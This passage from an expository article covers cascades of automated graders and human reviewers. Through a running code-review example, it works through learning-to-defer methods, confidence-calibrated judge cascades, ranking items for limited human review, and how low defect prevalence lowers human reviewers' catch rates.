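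Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this shortcut loses nothing if ranking items by the first classifier's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two classifiers' chances of being right. The simplest case is a second classifier that is equally likely to be right on every item. They also identify three situations where the shortcut can fail and demonstrate each with image classifiers.

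The confidence rule can do badly when the second classifier is a specialist. One experiment paired a small model trained on all kinds of images with a larger one trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the other pictures. When the larger model was trained on all the images, the confidence rule worked about as well as a rule that also used the second model's confidence. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog images, the confidence rule did much worse because it kept sending the dog specialist difficult pictures of other things. Similarly, an automated grader that passes every uncertain change to a security expert would send some changes outside their expertise, such as changes to page layout.

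Escalation also fails when labels are noisy. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in some classes, so that neither model could learn them. The first model had low confidence in these images and escalated them, but the second was no better at classifying them. Escalation would be similarly wasted in code review if a requirement were so ambiguous that H could only guess what the author meant.

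The third is a change in the data between training and use. Both models were trained on a set in which some classes had 500 images each and others had 50, then were tested on a set in which all classes were equally common. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence didn't show which images would benefit from being passed to the larger one.

Poor calibration does less harm than these failures if it doesn't change how the grader ranks the changes. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, 3% of the changes it gives a 3% chance of being defective are defective. If A's scores are all too low but still rank changes correctly, the team can move the cutoffs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which no one has in practice, and describes an alternative that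 chooses two cutoffs directly by minimising total cost.

Moving the cutoffs isn't enough if the scores are wrong by different amounts for different kinds of item. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Suppose A reports a 0.3% chance of a defect for each change in a group of database changes, but 2% of them are defective. With $m$ = $2,000, the pipeline accepts them at an expected loss of $40 each, when having H read them would have cost about $15 each.

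Even perfect calibration of A would not show how well H performs on the cases that are hard for A. In the example with hesitant passes, escalating is cheaper than rejecting the whole pile only if H catches more than about 86% of the defects in it. H's overall rate of 90% is only slightly higher. If H's and A's misses correlated at 0.3, H would catch 72% of the defects A missed. At that rate, the band with $m$ = $2,000 shrinks from 0.6%–4.1% to roughly 0.8%–1.6%. It disappears when H's catch rate falls to about 55%.

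Jitkrittum and colleagues address this by learning the escalation rule from a sample with known answers that both classifiers have judged. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the first model's output alone, where the second would do better. In all three situations, the learned rules gave higher accuracy for the same amount of escalation. They helped little when the second model's errors were hard to predict, and one rule fitted its training data closely but failed on new images, even though its network was tiny. A review team with a few hundred changes judged by both A and H might do better with a cruder rule, such as separate cutoffs for two or three kinds of change.

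### Guaranteeing agreement with people

Choosing a cutoff from a sample adds another source of error, because the grader may by chance have been more accurate on that sample than it is on other cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that accounts for this error when language models judge which of two responses is better. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance of exceeding that rate, $\delta$. Cheaper models judge first, cases where their confidence is too low go to stronger models, and the pipeline gives no verdict if the strongest model's confidence is also too low.

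The first step is to measure confidence. Jung and colleagues tried using the probability a model assigned to its own answer and asking the model to state its confidence, but both estimates were far too high. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Their replacement, called simulated annotators, shows the model a few examples of one person's preferences and asks it to predict that person's choice. It repeats this with examples from other people, typically five people in all, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 9.5 for GPT-4-turbo and from 37 to 7.5 for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model.

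Most of the method's benefit seems to come from showing the model examples and averaging over several prompts, rather than from simulating different people. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 11.3 points, preserving about 85% of the improvement.

The second step is to set a confidence threshold for each model using a calibration set, a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. For a threshold $\lambda$, the procedure takes the $n$ comparisons on which the model's confidence is at least $\lambda$ and counts the disagreements with the human majority, $k$. It then finds the highest true disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few disagreements:

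$$\hat{R}^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

$\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ comparisons if each has probability $R$ of being a disagreement. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, stopping at the last value that keeps the upper bound on the disagreement rate at or below $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a threshold that keeps 100 comparisons qualifies only if the model disagrees with people on five or fewer, so the measured rate can be at most half the 10% limit on the true rate.

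The third step extends this to several models. The procedure calibrates the second model only on comparisons the first was unsure of, and the third only on those that neither settled. With three models, each one's threshold may fail with probability at most $\delta/3$, so the chance that any fails is at most $\delta$. The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set,

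$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{the cascade gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used 500 comparisons for calibration, set $\delta$ to 10% and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of comparisons that received a verdict, and the costs count only calls to OpenAI's models:

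| Method | Agreement with people | Coverage | Cost relative to one GPT-4 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, 85% target, one simulated annotator | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, 85% target, five simulated annotators | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |
| Cascade, 80% target, one simulated annotator | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4, 80% target | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

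The cascades met their targets in about 90% to 91% of the splits, consistent with the guarantee. Without the statistical bound, which allows for chance, GPT-4 alone met the 85% target in only 54% of the splits. In that test, the threshold was the lowest one whose measured disagreement was within the target.

Going from one simulated annotator to five raises coverage by 2.3 points and takes an extra 2.2 GPT-4 passes per comparison, or about 95 passes for each additional verdict. Those passes are worth paying for if the additional comparisons would otherwise go to a person who costs 500 times as much as the model, as H does compared with A, but probably not if the team would otherwise leave them out.

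The comparisons that the cascade leaves for people are also harder for people to judge. With a 90% target, human annotators agreed with their own majority 81.5% of the time on the comparisons the cascade left undecided, and 90.2% of the time on those it judged. This suggests that the confidence measure detects real ambiguity, and that one person's verdict is less reliable on an escalated comparison than on the others.

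The guarantee covers only agreement with the human majority, which may be wrong, and only on comparisons that receive a verdict. It is also an average, so the cascade could meet its target overall while doing badly on one subject. For code changes, a guarantee of overall agreement would be nearly useless, because a program that passes everything matches a perfect reviewer's verdict 95% of the time. A review team would need separate limits on the share of defects among accepted changes and the share of sound changes among rejected ones.

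The proof also requires the calibration comparisons to come from the same source as the ones the cascade will judge. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by calibrating on responses from one set of chatbots and judging responses from another. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although it gave verdicts on only 55% of comparisons. This is reassuring about a new chatbot answering familiar kinds of question, but the test covered only one fairly mild change. If a new coding model made subtler mistakes that A passed with high confidence, the threshold from the old calibration set would accept A's verdicts, and the proof would no longer apply.

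### A cascade of rubric judges

Jung and colleagues' cascade could decline to answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied cascades that have to judge every item. The graders check responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a particular fact or how good an essay's grammar is. The first stage is a decision model, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. If the decision model's confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a language model. In the main experiment, this was GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

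Every grader judged the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human judgements. Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how each cascade would have performed. They compared it with the best single judge, which could be a language model or the decision model itself, possibly asked in a different way. To avoid flattering the cascade, they chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. With Jev as the first stage, the results were:

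| Responses judged | Accuracy of the best single judge | Cascade's gain, in points | Cost of matching the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −1.0 | 7% |
| Health advice from chatbots | 79.6% | +1.5 | 16% |
| Language learners' essays | 29.8% | −0.1 | 100% |
| Single turns of dialogue | 70.7% | −7.3 | 46% |
| Whole dialogues | 59.7% | −0.9 | 78% |
| Assistants' replies | 54.3% | −0.9 | 36% |
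| Long answers to questions | 71.5% | +0.6 | 39% |
| Dialogue replies, first set | 70.6% | −0.7 | 48% |
| Dialogue replies, second set | 74.6% | +0.8 | 31% |

The last column gives the cost of a cascade as accurate as the best language model, as a share of that model's cost. This share is below half on seven of the nine sets. The savings are possible because the three language models cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much as Jev when judging one criterion at a time.

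The cascades were no more accurate, however, and did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. The loss on single turns of dialogue was large because the best judge there was Jev itself, prompted to give a score instead of choosing a label. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold with hindsight, the largest gain was 2.0 points.

They varied the set-up in several ways, with similar results. Asking the language models to judge a whole rubric at once or to reason for longer raised the largest gain to 2.7 points, again with hindsight. Replacing them with more expensive models from the same companies gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge of either price. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points with the cheaper language models, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

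A cascade can be more accurate than its second grader only by keeping verdicts that the first grader gets right and the second would have got wrong. With Jev as the first grader, there were few such verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets in which most criteria had ordered levels, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. A cascade would keep these errors because the first grader is confident, but escalating them would rarely have helped.

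Jev's confidence was also only a modest guide to its errors. On six of those seven sets, a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one 57% to 70% of the time, where 50% would be chance. On the learners' essays the figure was 49%, so the cascade had no useful way to choose which essays to escalate and matched the best language model only by escalating nearly all of them.

Some of the shared errors may come from unreliable labels. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. This resembles the noisy-label case that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe, in which the second grader is no more likely than the first to match the label. The graders were also given the researchers' versions of most rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the human raters knew.

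These results fit with *Trust or Escalate*, even though its cascade agreed with people much more often than GPT-4 did. Most of that gain came from leaving more than a third of the comparisons undecided. With an 85% target, the full cascade covered 63% of comparisons, and GPT-4 alone covered 61% using the threshold that didn't allow for luck. The cheaper models in the cascade reduced the cost.

A person isn't always the better grader for the cases that remain undecided in a review pipeline. Rao and Callison-Burch scored individual human raters against the average of the other raters. On the learners' essays, people matched that average 51% of the time, while the best of the three language models matched the human label 30% of the time. On the long answers to questions, people scored 55% and the best language model scored 72%. The language model's lead there may mean little, since a rule based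 only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%.

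## Choosing which items people review

The escalation rule for A and H assumes that a team can buy as many reviews as it wants at $10 each. Many organisations instead have a fixed number of reviewers and far more items than they can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts each. The pipeline then has to rank items to decide which ones people review.

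### What a review is worth

The value of a review is the expected loss it prevents minus the expected loss that the reviewer's own mistakes add. It depends on what would happen to the item if nobody read it. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is defective, $c$ and $f$ the reviewer's catch and false-flag rates, and $L$ the $20 cost of rejecting a sound change. If the pipeline would otherwise accept the change, a review is worth

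$$V_{\text{accept}} = c\,p\,m - f(1-p)L,$$

because the reviewer may stop a defect but may also reject sound work. If the pipeline would otherwise reject the change, a review is worth

$$V_{\text{reject}} = (1-f)(1-p)L - (1-c)\,p\,m,$$

because the reviewer may rescue sound work but may also release a defect.

Suppose the pipeline accepts whatever A passes and rejects whatever A flags, unless H reads the change and decides otherwise. Before H's fee, the average value of a review is:

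| Change that H reads | $m$ = $100 | $m$ = $500 | $m$ = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that A passed (1.2% defective) | $0.05 | $4.21 | $19.82 |
| One that A flagged (30% defective) | $10.41 | −$1.44 | −$45.89 |

At $m$ = $2,000, when H reviews a change that A passed, the review prevents $20.81 of damage on average, and H's false flags cost $0.99. When H reviews a change that A flagged, the review saves $13.37 of sound work, but H also passes one defect in ten, which costs $59.26, so the team would lose money on these reviews even if H charged no fee. At $m$ = $100, reviewing a flagged change is worth slightly more than H's $10 fee, and reviewing a passed change is worth almost nothing.

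If the team pays H a salary, H's pay doesn't depend on which changes H reads, so only the ranking of the two piles matters. The flagged pile is the better use of H's time when $m$, the cost of a miss, is below about $359, and the passed pile is better above that. Above $451, H shouldn't read flagged changes even when there is nothing else to do.

Reviews also take different amounts of time, so the team should rank changes by value per minute of review. In an hour, H could do two 30-minute reviews worth $16 each, for a total of $32, or six 10-minute reviews worth $8 each, for a total of $48.

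The ranking should measure the value of a review against the best decision available for an unread change. At $m$ = $2,000, accepting one of A's passes unread costs $23.12 on average, and rejecting it costs $19.77. A team that can't read all of A's passes would do slightly better to reject the rest. Compared with that policy, a review is worth $16.47, rather than the $19.82 it is worth compared with accepting them.

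With the best default, a review is worth most when accepting and rejecting the change unread would cost the same. That happens at $p = L/(L+m)$, which is about 1% when $m$ is $2,000, so a borderline change is about 99% likely to be sound. Limited reviewing time narrows the range around this point that is worth reviewing, as a higher fee would. If all reviews take equally long and H has time only for those worth at least $15, the range shrinks from 0.6%–4.1% to 0.9%–1.8%.

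### Errors that a reviewer can correct

The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer can catch the particular error. For example, if A's and H's misses correlated at 0.3, H would catch only 72% of the defects that A passed, and having H review one of A's passes at $m$ = $2,000 would be worth $15.66 instead of $19.82.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, build this into a score for ranking a language model's answers:

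$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}.$$

Here $r$ is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, $h$ is the severity of the error, $q$ is the cost of the review, and $c$ measures how easily a reviewer could correct the error. $c$ is high when the evidence shows exactly what is wrong and allows only one clear correction. A wrong number copied from a table gets a $c$ of 1. A claim that exaggerates the scope of a finding gets 0.09, because the source may show that the claim goes too far without showing how to reword it.

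They tested the score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained errors of five kinds that the researchers had inserted. Fixed rules determined whether a reviewed error counted as corrected. The table gives the share of wrong answers that remained uncorrected:

| Share of answers reviewed | Ranked by risk alone | Ranked by review value | Best possible |
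|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The two rankings were almost equally good at finding errors. With 144 reviews, a fifth of the total, nearly all the items each ranking selected were wrong answers. But the review-value ranking selected about 102 errors that the rules counted as correctable, compared with about 43 for the risk ranking.

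This result comes partly from the test's design. Both the values of $c$ and the correction rules depend on the kind of error the researchers inserted, so the ranking favours the kinds that the rules can correct. When the researchers raised the assumed values behind $c$ by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The review-value ranking also left 67% of the severity-weighted wrongness outside the queue, compared with 55% for the risk ranking. In the run that the researchers broke down by error type, reviewers read none of the exaggerated claims.

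A pipeline that only accepts or rejects has less reason to avoid errors that are hard to correct, because a reviewer can reject an exaggerated claim without knowing how to reword it. The score used by Park and colleagues, however, gives no credit for withholding an answer. For code review, the equivalent of $c$ is the chance that H catches a given kind of defect. The score also assumes that an unread answer reaches the user. If it were applied to changes that A has flagged and the pipeline already rejects, it would rank first the changes that H should leave alone when $m$ is $2,000.

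In a smaller pilot with 200 answers, 100 of them wrong, a language model verifier estimated the risk. With 40 reviews, ranking by risk alone led to 25 corrections, and ranking by both risk and $c$ led to 36. Adding severity reduced the number to 28. The pilot shows that the effect doesn't require the risk scores from the main test, but it used the same kinds of inserted error and the same correction rules. Three of the five error types had only 17 examples each, and the verifier's ranking left 14 of the 17 reversed claims unreviewed. No people reviewed answers in either test, so neither measures how often a person would correct the errors.

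### Spare reviews for borderline papers

Academic conferences face a similar choice when they have more reviewers than they need to give every paper the minimum number of reviews. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the spare reviews to papers near the acceptance boundary, where one more opinion is most likely to change the outcome. A language model would rank the papers to identify these before any person had read them. The ranking would be used only to assign reviews, and the people deciding which papers to accept wouldn't see it.

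The model compares papers two at a time and chooses the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the results into a score $\theta$ for each paper, chosen so that the probability of paper $i$ beating paper $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The conference ranks papers by score and selects a band around the percentile where it expects acceptances to end. Suppose there are $N$ papers and $sN$ spare reviews, with at most one for each paper. If a share $\rho$ of the selected papers really are borderline, $\rho sN$ of the reviews reach borderline papers. Choosing at random would reach $s^2N$. If a review of a borderline paper is more likely to change the outcome than a review of another paper, by a margin $\Delta$, the expected number of improved decisions is

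$$(\rho s - s^2)\,N\Delta.$$

To estimate $\rho$, Epstein and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to run 20,000 comparisons on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, at a cost of about $120. They defined the true borderline papers by the conference's own decisions and scores. GPT-5-mini's band overlapped with that group by 41%, compared with 30% expected by chance. To estimate $\Delta$, they removed one review at a time from papers with at least four and checked whether a statistical model of the conference's decisions changed its prediction. This happened 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others.

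For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, these figures imply about 24 improved decisions. The 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ runs from 0.3 to 4.5 points, so the number could be from 3 to 45, before allowing for uncertainty in $\rho$. A perfect ranking would improve only about 151. The changed decisions may not all be improvements, because removing a review shows whether a prediction changes but not which prediction is right. Epstein and colleagues describe the estimates as retrospective proxies and say that randomly assigning extra reviews would measure the effect properly.

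The language model was also better at recognising top papers than at separating papers near the cutoff, where this proposal relies on the ranking. Still, the ranking costs only about $75 per improved decision by Epstein and colleagues' estimate, which assumes a bulk discount, and the conference would be using the spare reviews anyway.

Epstein and colleagues consider several objections. A conference might prefer to spend the reviews on finding the very best papers, or on giving feedback to weak ones. The model might be biased towards certain kinds of paper, although this would affect how much scrutiny papers receive more than whether they are accepted. An author who could predict the ranking might try to attract or avoid an extra review. Epstein and colleagues recommend assigning some of the spare reviews at random, so that an extra review doesn't reveal that a paper is borderline. Random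 reviews can also help measure graders' errors.

Having people review items near the acceptance boundary makes sense here because the formula gives equal weight to correcting a wrong acceptance and correcting a wrong rejection. A code-review team can't weight the two errors equally when a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false flag.

### Finding judgments that depend on the weights

Closeness to a boundary can also be a poor guide when a grader combines several criteria into one verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing such verdicts for review. It used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two AI systems on four criteria and named an overall winner. A rule that weighted the criteria equally picked a winner in 26,710 comparisons. In 487 of these, it picked the system the person had ranked second.

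In 2,222 comparisons, two criteria favoured the rule's winner, one favoured the other system and the fourth was a tie. If the dissenting criterion deserved twice the weight of each of the others, neither system would win. Pan and colleagues used the size of this contested group as their main review budget, 8.3% of the total, and measured how many of the 487 errors each ranking put in the queue:

| Comparisons reviewed first | 1% budget | 8.3% budget | 20% budget |
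|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Smallest margin of victory | 3% | 27% | 64% |
| Contested group, then others at random | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Highest risk, from a model trained on earlier errors | 13% | 54% | 76% |

Ranking by margin did poorly at the 8.3% budget because a contested comparison has the same margin as one in which a single criterion favours the winner and the other three are ties. Changing the weights can reverse the first but not the second. Reviewing the contested group instead caught twice as many errors and required no training data.

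The trained model did no better than the contested group at the 8.3% budget, but it did better at the smallest and largest budgets because it could rank comparisons within the group and outside it. When Pan and colleagues counted a pick as wrong if the person had called a tie, the model captured 32% of the errors at the 8.3% budget, compared with 24% for the contested group.

These figures count all the errors in the queue, and reviewers would correct only some of them. The contested group contains 263 of the 487 wrong picks and about 1,739 right ones, and the rest are ties. A reviewer with H's error rates would correct about 237 of the wrong picks and overturn about 87 of the right ones, for a net gain of about 150 correct picks.

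### Training the grader and the hand-over rule together

All these rankings assume the automated grader is fixed. Learning to defer instead trains a model both to make predictions and to decide which cases to hand over to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it as an extension of methods like Chow's. Those methods apply a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to predict, which treats the person as equally reliable on every case.

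Their example is a model that detects melanoma and is often wrong about an unpigmented form of the disease. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should make the prediction anyway. Madras and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise the loss of the whole system,

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} \ell(y_i, a_i) \; + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{handed over}} \ell(y_i, b_i).$$

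The first sum covers the cases the model decides alone, and the second covers those it hands to the person. For case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, $a_i$ is the model's answer, and $b_i$ is the person's answer. The loss from a wrong answer is $\ell$. If the person's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the older method.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. A team could estimate the two probabilities separately and compare them, but the model's training would then not account for the expert's strengths.

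They illustrate the problem with two groups of cases. An expert judges the larger group perfectly, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained together with the hand-over rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn to judge the smaller one well. Applying this to A and H would mean training A to catch the defects that H tends to miss, and accepting that A will be worse at those H catches easily.

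Their training method treats "hand over" as one more answer the model can give. Let $q_y$ be the probability the model assigns to the right answer and $q_\perp$ the probability it assigns to handing over, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The loss on each training case is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert is right}]\,\log q_\perp.$$

The second term rewards handing over a case only when the expert got that case right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises it will follow the best rule. If the most likely answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.37 (0.7/1.9) to that answer and 0.47 (0.9/1.9) to handing over, so it hands over the case.

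A code-review team would have to use the more general version of the method, which lets some errors count more than others. It would also need training cases that have both the right answer and H's verdict. A team that buys A as a finished product can't retrain it, but can still learn a hand-over rule from A's outputs, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did.

### Limited capacity and queues

Learning to defer in this form doesn't limit how many cases a person receives. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches and sets a maximum number for each expert in each batch. A plan that respects a monthly limit may still be impossible to carry out, because a person who can read 1,000 changes a month can't necessarily read 200 on one Monday. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns how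 good each grader is while the system is running, subject to long-run limits on each grader's workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also lets a person's accuracy change as work accumulates.

If items can wait, sending one to a person delays the others. Lykouris and Weng study this in content moderation, where platforms often send people the posts whose predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds. They point out that the thresholds don't adjust when posts surge or reviewers are absent, and that a post's average predicted harm doesn't show how much a review could help.

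For example, suppose half the posts of one type do $1 of harm and half bring $1 of benefit. This type is exactly borderline, but a correct review saves only $0.50 a post on average. In another type, 95% of posts bring $10 of benefit and 5% do $100 of harm. The average post is clearly worth keeping, but a correct review saves $5 a post on average by finding the harmful ones. Reviewers should see the second type first, although it is further from the boundary.

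Their algorithm sends a post to reviewers if the loss a review would prevent, over the time people will be viewing the post, exceeds the estimated loss from delaying other posts. It estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so as the queue grows, a review must prevent a larger loss for the post to be added.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model's answers. Their best policy sends an answer to an expert when its chance of being right is below

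$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $M(b)$ is the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the delay it causes when $b$ answers are already waiting. In the experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting answer cost 0.03 per round. If experts could respond immediately, the policy would send them any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The experts finished a review in 35% of rounds, which lowers the threshold to at most about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows.

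The system must also estimate how reliable the model is, but it can check an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop sending those answers to experts and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, which sends more answers to experts until the evidence improves. Lykouris and Weng instead send some posts to reviewers specifically to collect labels, with at most one such post waiting at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

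Saketos and colleagues tested their method on questions that Qwen models had answered 20 times each, using agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, agreement was a weak predictor of accuracy. When all 20 of the larger model's answers matched, they were right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method. On mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, the same policy was competitive with their main method.

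Both queueing models assume that the human reviewer is always right. H flags about 6% of the changes that A passes, but only 1.2% of the changes that A passes are defective, so most of these flags are mistakes. At $m$ = $500, a system that learned A's reliability from H's verdicts would send H every change A passed, even though reviewing such a change is worth only $4.21.

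## How a person's accuracy depends on their place in the pipeline

Every total so far uses a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-flag rate for H, whether H reads all 10,000 changes, only those A passed or only those A flagged. But the share of defects H catches can depend on how common defects are in what H reads, whether H knows what A decided, and how many changes A sends on. Nearly a third of the changes A flagged are defective, compared with about 1 in 86 of those A passed.

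### Rare defects

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, they also decided much faster that a display had no tool.

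Professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one found each of the other eight.

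The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. Only one radiologist read each test case in the clinic, so the 30% figure comes from 50 readings and could be several percentage points off.

The remedy depends on why misses increase. If people become more reluctant to flag, a team can ask them to flag more readily and accept more false flags, but this won't help much if they have stopped paying attention. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work in which prevalence did not affect radiologists' ability to tell diseased from healthy cases, which points to reluctance. Their own results are less clear. In the standard bell-curve model of such judgments, enough reluctance to raise misses from 12% to 30% would also cut false flags from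 27% to about 10%. The false-flag rate fell only to 20%, although with 50 healthy cases the difference from the model's prediction could be due to chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses in attention. In a study of 60 people from the general population, they compared searches with 10% and 50% target prevalence.

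People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who finds a defect every week may still see one type of security flaw only once a year.

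Suppose a team measured H's 90% catch rate and 5% false-flag rate on a test set in which half the changes were defective, and that rarity affects H as much as it affected the radiologists. On the changes A passed, H's miss rate would then rise from 10% to 25%, and the false-flag rate would fall from 5% to about 3.7%. H would catch 75 of the 100 defects among those changes instead of 90. Having H check A's passes would be the cheapest design when $m$ was between about $1,240 and $3,120, a much narrower range than the $1,056 to $7,575 found earlier. Nearly a third of the changes A flagged are defective, which is much closer to the test set's proportion, so H's measured rates should be more accurate there.

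None of these experiments involved code. The size of the effect could be quite different in code review, because reviewers often have to work out what a program will do to find a bug, whereas finding a tumour is largely a matter of noticing it. Still, a reviewer who has just read 80 good changes in a row may well put less effort into working out the next one.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*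 found that planting test cases among the scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Planting enough defects to raise their share of A's passes to half would also be expensive. A team would have to add 8,450 defective changes, and H would charge $84,500 to read them. Occasional bursts with feedback would cost much less.

### When passing everything is the safest guess

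Some reluctance to flag is reasonable. Evans and colleagues point out that someone who thinks they have seen something very rare is usually mistaken. Likewise, when H finds an apparent fault in a change that A passed, the change has only a 17% chance of being defective, as found earlier. If H knows this and wants to be right as often as possible, H should pass the change anyway.

H could be right on 98.8% of the changes in the pile A passed by passing them all, but would then catch no defects. Flagging every apparent fault would catch 90 defects but lower H's accuracy to 94.9%. H could be tempted to pass everything even without A, since passing all 10,000 incoming changes is slightly more accurate than flagging every apparent fault. The most accurate answer always matches what H found in the code only in A's flagged pile, where H's flags are right 88% of the time.

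H needs to flag even changes that are probably sound. At $m$ = $2,000, the pipeline should reject any change with more than about a 1% chance of being defective. To get this from H, a team can either ask H to report only what the code shows and let the pipeline account for prevalence and costs, or tell H what each kind of mistake costs. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy does neither and encourages them to approve everything.

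### Repeating an earlier verdict

An earlier grader's verdict can also outweigh what a person sees in the code. Suppose half of a set of changes are defective. The first grader is right 80% of the time and the second 70%, on both sound and defective changes. The second sees the first's verdict before giving a verdict.

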